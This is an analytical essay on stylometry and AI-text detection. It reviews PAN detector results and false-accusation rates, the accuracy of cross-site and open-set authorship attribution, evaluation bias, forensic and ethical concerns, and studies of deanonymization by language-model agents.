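PAN turned to generated text in 2024. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, present the work as a continuation of PAN's long-running authorship verification tasks. The 2025 data include the Extended Brennan-Greenstadt corpus, from Greenstadt's lab, and the Riddell-Juola corpus, from the replication of the lab's experiment, along with nineteenth-century fiction and news articles. The organisers chose the lab's corpus because its writers had tried to hide their style, and they wanted to see whether text by such people would look machine-written.

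To make the machine texts, GPT-4o summarised each human essay and listed its stylistic traits. Fourteen language models then wrote essays from these notes, so that the human and machine texts covered the same topics. Twenty-four teams submitted detectors. PAN ranks the detectors by the mean of five measures. The rate of false accusations is not one of them, but the organisers report it separately.

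| 2025 system | Mean score | Human texts flagged as machine | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macko (winner) | 0.989 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Liu and colleagues (third) | 0.928 | 0.5% | 12.0% |
| Word-frequency baseline | 0.922 | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Huang and colleagues (21st) | 0.870 | 100% | 0% |
| Binoculars baseline | 0.863 | 26.3% | 17.3% |

The fourth row is worth pausing on. This detector labelled every human text as machine-written and still scored 0.870, ahead of several systems that could tell the difference. Machine texts outnumbered human ones in the test, and some of its parts contained no human writing at all, so a system lost fairly little by accusing everyone. (Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two language models, deserves some allowance. Its developers had set it to avoid false accusations, while PAN tuned it for overall accuracy.)

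The chance that a flagged essay was written by a person depends on these error rates and on how common machine text is. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, of which 50 are machine-written. At the winner's error rates, the detector would flag about 49 of those and six of the 950 human essays, so roughly one in ten flagged essays would be human-written. The word-frequency baseline, which beat 16 of the 24 teams, would flag about 45 machine essays and 101 human ones, so more than two thirds of the essays it flagged would be human-written.

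### What happens when the text changes

PAN's detectors still classified essays as human-written when people had disguised their style for the lab. This makes sense, because those people were trying to hide their identity from someone who knew their writing and had never seen a chatbot. The test included only 45 essays from the lab's corpus and 27 from the replication.

Bevendorff and colleagues altered some machine-written texts by automatic paraphrasing and others by asking the model to write in an unusual style. Paraphrasing was the most effective way to avoid detection, and the winning detector missed 42% of the paraphrased texts. But it damaged the prose so much that the organisers advise caution about the result. Some simple style instructions defeated most detectors most of the time but did not affect the winner. Its developer had trained it on partly altered text and chosen the final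 version by its performance on outside data.

Teams from ELOQUENT, a partner lab that tries to defeat the detectors, had more success. They generated texts from summaries of 22 human texts. PAN's detectors missed an average of about 62% of the machine texts in the most effective set.

They also flagged the 22 human originals 15% of the time. They must have flagged more than two of these texts, because flagging two of the 22 every time would produce a rate of only 9%. The organisers are therefore wrong to attribute the errors entirely to two texts, an extract from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models.

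Text written partly by a person and partly by a machine is harder to identify than text written by either alone. A separate task in 2025 required sorting text into six categories, including human drafts that a machine had polished and machine drafts that a person had edited, and the best F1 was 0.65. Many people now write with some help from a chatbot, so this score is probably a better guide to everyday use than the winning 0.989 in the other task.

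According to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), the organisers instructed that year's models to mimic particular human authors. The lab's McCarthy exercise had asked people to do something similar. The imitation did not defeat the best detectors. In the final ranking, reproduced in Thorat's *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (2026), the top system had a mean score of 0.975, Thorat's came second with 0.974, and the previous year's winning method, which the organisers ran as a baseline, scored 0.968.

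On ELOQUENT's altered texts, Thorat's score fell to 0.911. C@1, a form of accuracy that gives partial credit for declining to answer, fell further, from 0.962 to 0.844. Even on the main test, another of his classifiers had a C@1 of only 0.797. It nearly always gave machine texts higher scores than human ones, but the cutoff between the two was in the wrong place. Users of such a detector see only the verdict, so the good ranking would not help them. Thorat's leaderboard gives no rates of false accusation, so the 2025 figures remain the better guide to that risk.

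Commercial detectors can be much more cautious about labeling text as machine-written. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram, which the NeurIPS conference used to screen submissions to its position paper track. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, or 0.02%. This caution meant that it missed machine-written text, and how much it missed depended strongly on which version of a language model had rewritten the abstract. A detector's results on last year's models are therefore a poor guide to what it will catch now, and its results on scientific abstracts do not establish how it treats a schoolchild's essay.

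### Old features in new detectors

Seven of the 21 teams that described their 2025 systems used stylometric features, such as function words and sentence length. The winner fine-tuned a language model instead.

Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, explains why such features can perform worse than expected. In a related PAN task, detectors had to distinguish human from machine solutions to problems. All the training problems were mathematical, while 84% of the test came from other fields, mostly business. A "Final Answer" label typical of one model appeared in 93.6% of the training texts but in none of the test texts, so a feature that seemed excellent in training was useless on the test.

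Condrey removed features of that kind and added measures of vocabulary that can be calculated for a text on any subject, such as the share of words that occur only once. These measures raised F1 by 0.172 on validation texts that resembled the training data, but by only 0.009 on the real test, where the classifier reached 0.69. Condrey won the task with 0.85 by having two of Anthropic's Claude models classify the texts and using the stylometric classifier only when the models gave different answers.

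In the main 2026 detection task, Condrey combined 44 stylometric features with other classifiers and came seventh, with a mean score of 0.887. The resemblance between some of those features and the lab's Writeprints-Static list isn't evidence of borrowing, because measures of sentence length and vocabulary richness are decades older than PSAL. PAN did, however, demonstrably use the lab's corpus.

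### Where the researchers went next

Greenstadt herself seems to have published little about prose written by language models. Her former students have spread out across computer science.

Aylin Caliskan's research moved from what language reveals about an author to the social prejudices it reflects. In 2017 she published a paper in *Science* with Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan, who had also worked on the code study. It showed that word embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent words, had picked up human prejudices from the text they were built on. For instance, European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were. Caliskan later joined the University of Washington, where she has continued to study bias in AI.

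Sadia Afroz stayed closer to stylometry at first. In 2014 she, Caliskan, Greenstadt and others published a method for linking several accounts on underground forums to the same person. She then worked on internet censorship and on websites that block users of the anonymity network Tor. Rebekah Overdorf and Greenstadt studied how well attribution carries over between blogs, tweets and Reddit comments. Overdorf later investigated manipulation on social media, including networks of accounts that created fake trending topics on Twitter.

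## How reliable is stylometry, and when is it right to use it?

Brennan and colleagues ended their 2012 paper by warning against relying on stylometry in sensitive cases that require high certainty about who wrote a text, unless there is almost no chance that the writer disguised their style. Courts in Britain and the United States had already heard stylometric evidence. In the 1990s, English courts accepted the "cusum" (cumulative sum) method, which measures how consistent a feature of style is across documents. Some of the evidence was meant to show that someone had tampered with a confession. Forensic scientists attacked the method's accuracy, and a fierce controversy followed.

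Disguise is only one way to arrive at the wrong name, however. Stylometry also makes mistakes about people who are hiding nothing.

### Writing for a different audience

For over two years, a member of the White House staff ran an anonymous Twitter account that insulted colleagues. An employer looking for the author of such an account would probably have the staff's emails but not their tweets. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016), in *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, tested how well attribution works when the known writing and the anonymous writing come from different kinds of sources.

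The researchers found people who had publicly linked their Twitter account to a WordPress blog or a Reddit account. About 200 bloggers and 100 Reddit users had written the required 10,000 words on both sites. The researchers cut the writing into 500-word documents, combining tweets to reach that length, and used up to 50 candidate authors at a time. They kept each post whole so the classifier could not match two halves of the same post, which was a risk in the lab's earlier tests. Accuracy was 83.5% when the training and test documents came from the same site and 34.3% when they came from different sites.

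When a model trained on ten candidates' blogs was tested on their tweets, using only the features that change least from one site to another lowered accuracy from 37.6% to about 31%, because the features that best distinguish people are also the ones that a change of site distorts most. Methods such as adding other people's writing from the second site to the training data and averaging the results over several documents raised accuracy to as much as 70%. But averaging needs a lot of anonymous text, and a whistleblower may write only one letter.

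Overdorf and Greenstadt also tested their classifier on three real pseudonyms whose owners had since come forward, with ten candidates for each. It attributed 70% of the documents from the "Fake Steve Jobs" blog to Daniel Lyons, its real author, and all of them after averaging. The best result was 22% for a parody account called Invisible Obama and 5%, worse than guessing, for the novelist Catherine Webb, who was tweeting as Claire North. Three cases are too few to establish a success rate, and an analyst with a new case can't know which of the three it resembles.

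### When the author is not on the list

Overdorf and Greenstadt point out that if ten White House staff members were candidates and none had written the tweets, their method would still name one of the ten. Stolerman, Overdorf and colleagues had already studied this problem at the lab in *Breaking the Closed-World Assumption in Stylometric Authorship Attribution* (2014). They call the classifier's pick in such a case the "least-worst" choice, because even the closest candidate's style may be a poor match.

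In the lab's threat model, an employer named Bob wants to know which of his 100 employees wrote Alice's letter. Suppose his program is right 90% of the time when the author is an employee, and there is an even chance that the author is an outsider, such as a former employee. Out of 100 such letters, employees wrote 50, and the program attributes 45 of those correctly and five to the wrong colleague. It attributes all 50 of the outsiders' letters to innocent employees. The person it names is therefore the author only 45% of the time.

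The lab based its figure of over 90% on the assumption that the letter came from inside the company. The details in the letter are reasonable evidence that it did, but former staff and contractors know such details too. The 90% is also optimistic. Stolerman and colleagues put the accuracy of the best methods at over 90% for 50 authors but only over 80% for 100. At 80% accuracy, the chance that Bob has the right person falls to 40%. That chance could be far lower if a public letter differs from office email as much as tweets differ from blogs.

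A program's accuracy on a test set is the share of texts it attributes correctly when the tester has included the true author among the candidates. The probability that a named person is guilty depends on that accuracy, on how likely the true author was to be on the list, and on all the other evidence. If Alice could not have known about the unpaid overtime, a stylistic match should count for little. The probability that a person wrote a text flagged as machine-written also depends partly on how common machine-written text is among the texts checked.

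Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, give a general formula for the share of named people who are the right ones:

precision = p × T / (p × T + p × W + (1 − p) × F)

Here p is the chance that the author is among the candidates. When the author is among them, T is the chance that the program names the right person and W is the chance that it names a wrong one. F is the chance that it names anybody when the author is missing. Bob's program can't decline to answer, so its F is 1. Its T is 0.9 and its W is 0.1, which gives a precision of 0.45.

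The formula shows how much Bob would gain from a program that can decline to name anyone. Suppose a cautious program names the right employee for 70% of staff letters and a wrong one for 2%, and names an employee for only 4% of outsiders' letters. Out of 100 letters, 50 of them from staff, it makes 38 accusations, and 35 of those (92%) are correct. But it leaves 14 of the staff letters unattributed.

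Stolerman and colleagues built a program of this kind, called classify-verify. A classifier picks the closest candidate, then a second test checks whether the match is good enough and returns "unknown" if it isn't. On the lab's extended corpus and 50 blogs, they reported an F1 of 0.87 for open-set problems, about the same as ordinary classifiers on closed sets. The program also rejected most of the disguised essays in the lab's corpus, although the missing control group makes that result hard to interpret.

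The weak point is the threshold for a good match. A version of the second test that allowed for how much each author's style varies did better than the simpler version on the lab's corpus but worse on the blogs. The underlying classifier also did much better on the lab's corpus (an F1 of 0.93) than on the blogs (0.64), so a threshold that works on one collection may fail on another.

*Git Blame Who?* (2017), a study of who wrote fragments of computer code, recommends setting the threshold on similar material before introducing the samples of interest, which also prevents an investigator from adjusting it until a favoured suspect passes. The study's own test was demanding, with far more samples by outsiders (317,625) than by suspects (57,750). The problem also arises outside the lab's data. In *Open Set Authorship Attribution toward Demystifying Victorian Periodicals*, Badirli, Borgo Ton and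 colleagues (2019) found that a simple classifier was almost perfect on a closed set of Victorian authors, but that large open sets required more robust methods.

### Tests that reward the wrong clues

All these error rates come from test collections, which can contain clues that a real case would not. Bevendorff, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation in the Evaluation of Authorship Verification*, discovered this when a deliberately basic verifier they had built performed suspiciously well. It compared two texts by seven simple measures, mostly based on three-character sequences. It was 76.8% accurate on PAN's 2015 data, about a point better than that year's winner, and came first on one of the 2014 collections, but it had little success on other verification problems.

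The researchers traced most of the performance to a measure that gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the collection. PAN had made its hundreds of 2015 test cases from only 15 plays by six authors, so two extracts by the same author might share the names of characters. Differences in how transcribers had typed quotation marks and ellipses could also reveal whether two extracts shared an author. When the researchers calculated rarity from an unrelated collection of English, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 59.8% (guessing would score 50%). A forensic linguist has one case and can't draw on hundreds of others involving the same few authors.

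Bevendorff and colleagues then assembled 274 cleaner pairs of texts from old adventure and science-fiction novels. They removed formatting quirks and took the two texts in each same-author pair from different books. The rarity-weighted measure, used alone, was 74% accurate on PAN's data and 57% accurate on the new pairs, though other measures still reached 70%. So style does seem to identify authors, but less well than the contest results implied.

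This probably affects PAN's author-masking scores too, since the organisers calculated them with verifiers and texts from the same period. A masking program could have gained points by changing typographical clues that had nothing to do with style. PAN has since made its tests harder. *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Verification* announced a test set with no authors or topics from the training data. It also announced a later task in which participants would act as judges in court and reliability would count most.

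### Fraudsters and whistleblowers

The case for using stylometry in forensics is that language is sometimes the main evidence, as with an anonymous threat or a doubtful suicide note. A 2009 report for the FBI, quoted by Brennan and colleagues, described a growing need to identify writers from typed text now that handwriting is rarer. Greenstadt's *Using Stylometry to Attribute Programmers and Writers* (2017) described such work, including the lab's method for linking accounts on underground hacker forums.

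The error rates count against this, as does the lab's own finding that an amateur can imitate someone else well enough to mislead a classifier. Supporters can reply that a match need only be a lead, which investigators then check against other evidence. That is a good answer only if the checking is independent, and it isn't if investigators use the match to choose whose computer to search and to interpret what they find there.

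It also assumes that the investigator is accountable to someone. A court can exclude weak evidence, and a defendant can challenge it, but an employee whom Bob dismisses may never learn that he used stylometry.

Legal protection might do little to keep a writer anonymous. According to the survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, the games company Machine Zone sued an anonymous reviewer and tried to make the website Glassdoor identify them. A trial court ordered Glassdoor to do so, but an appeal court reversed the order. The company could have tried to identify the reviewer through stylometry without Glassdoor's help.

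The survey simulates that search with 17 writers from the Riddell-Juola corpus, using one person's earlier writing as the "anonymous" review. The classifier ranked the true author first, with a probability of about 18%, compared with 6% for a random guess. After translation into German and back, the author dropped to third place. The simulation shows the danger, as intended, but it also shows that ranking first can be weak evidence of authorship, since the classifier still assigned a probability of about 82% to the other writers combined.

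Greenstadt's lab released tools for both identifying authors and disguising authorship. Drexel University's announcement presented JStylo as a way to expose deceptive authors, with the Amina Arraf hoax as its example, and Anonymouth as protection for anonymous speakers. The example slightly overstates stylometry's role, since Brennan and colleagues say that other forensic methods uncovered the hoax and stylometry supported the finding afterwards. Greenstadt hoped the programs would let people outside the lab learn about the issue. Attribution software already existed, so keeping JStylo private would not have stopped others from trying to identify anonymous writers, who had few ways to judge their own risk.

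That argument was stronger in 2011 than it is now, because Anonymouth is obsolete and attribution methods have kept improving. A whistleblower who trusts an old disguise tool may write more than they would have without it, and so be easier to identify.

The 2012 paper acknowledges funding from Intel and from DARPA, the US military's research agency. A military funder might want to identify anonymous writers, protect its own anonymous writers, or learn how far to trust the technology, but the acknowledgement includes no reason for the funding. The lab did publish results that would disappoint anyone hoping for a reliable identification tool.

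Disguising authorship can also protect wrongdoers, including people who harass others anonymously. The survey argues that this worry should not be overstated, because much stylometry research serves forensic purposes and provides a balance. That offers some reassurance to society in general, but not much to a person whose harasser is successfully disguised. A better defence of obfuscation is that investigators of serious crimes usually have other evidence, while an anonymous critic who has been identified can't become anonymous again.

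Daniel Domscheit-Berg, a former WikiLeaks spokesman, said stylometry would have revealed that two people were behind all the organisation's documents. He added that its official number of volunteers was "grotesquely exaggerated". An analysis would have corrected that false public claim, but it would also have shown WikiLeaks's enemies how few people they needed to find.

At NYU, Greenstadt has continued to look for protective uses of stylometry. Weerasinghe, Singh and Greenstadt linked Reddit accounts run by the same person, to help communities find people who spread disinformation through several accounts. With 40 comments per account, the model scored an AUC of 0.95, meaning a same-author pair gets a higher score than a different-author pair 95% of the time. Moderators should still be careful, because ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, and wrongly linking even 1% of the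 different-author pairs would produce some 500,000 false links.

### Identification by language models

Someone trying to identify an author used to need a list of suspects. Lermen and colleagues gave a language-model agent web access and summaries of what 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News had posted. The researchers knew who the users were because all of them had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and they removed the names and links before the test. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. It also named 11 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews. The researchers judged nine of those names to be right, though they could not fully verify them.

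These agents mostly used content (jobs, places, interests and projects). *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) relied more on style. It gave a language model measurements such as sentence length and vocabulary to compare news articles. With 500 sample articles per author, the model recognised one target journalist's work with an F1 of 0.827. The score fell to 0.595 with three targets to tell apart and 0.363 with ten. Without a list of targets, the model succeeded only when the researchers had prepared a database of journalists' writing.

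| Test | Candidates | Correctly identified | Share of names that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen: Hacker News users | anyone on the web | 67% | 90% |
| Lermen: LinkedIn users' Hacker News accounts | about 89,000 accounts | 45% | 99% |
| Lermen: Reddit users, from film comments only | 9,781 accounts | 2.8% | 99% |
| Zhang: journalists, with database | journalists in the database or on the web | 7.8% | not given |
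| Zhang: journalists, no database | anyone on the web | 0% | not given |

The contrast does not prove that content always reveals more than style, because the people and texts differ. Journalists on the same beat write about the same subjects, and news writing is fairly uniform. But the amount of content mattered a lot in the film comments. At 90% precision, Lermen and colleagues identified 3% of the people who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

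The content results are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that someone who links their LinkedIn profile has little reason to be discreet. In most of their tests, every person also had a match to find. They estimate that if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, one version of their method would still find 9% of matchable users at 90% precision. By their formula, that precision requires the method to name someone for only about one in a million of the profiles without a match. They had about 5,000 such profiles to test. Even if the method made no errors on any of them, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as six in 10,000. At that rate, fewer than 2% of the people it named would be the right ones.

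However, the models in both studies are no longer the strongest available, so the results may understate what current systems can do. People also tend to post more than once. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an earlier Reddit experiment in which the true author was among the top eight candidates 2% of the time when the attacker had one comment and 93% of the time when the attacker had 16. Disguising each post separately may still leave a pattern across them.

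Rewriting a text with a language model is a fair defence against comparisons of style. In Zhang and Zhang's test, it reduced the share of articles whose author was among the agent's top three guesses from 15.6% to 1.2%. It gives little protection to a whistleblower whose letter describes a meeting that only four people attended, because the content itself narrows down who wrote it.

Lermen and colleagues published their findings but withheld their code and data. They argued that capable attackers could already do the same, and that users and websites needed the warning. Greenstadt's lab had made a similar argument for informing the public, but released its software. Lermen and colleagues had better reason to withhold theirs, since their data described real people and they had no equivalent of Anonymouth to offer those people.
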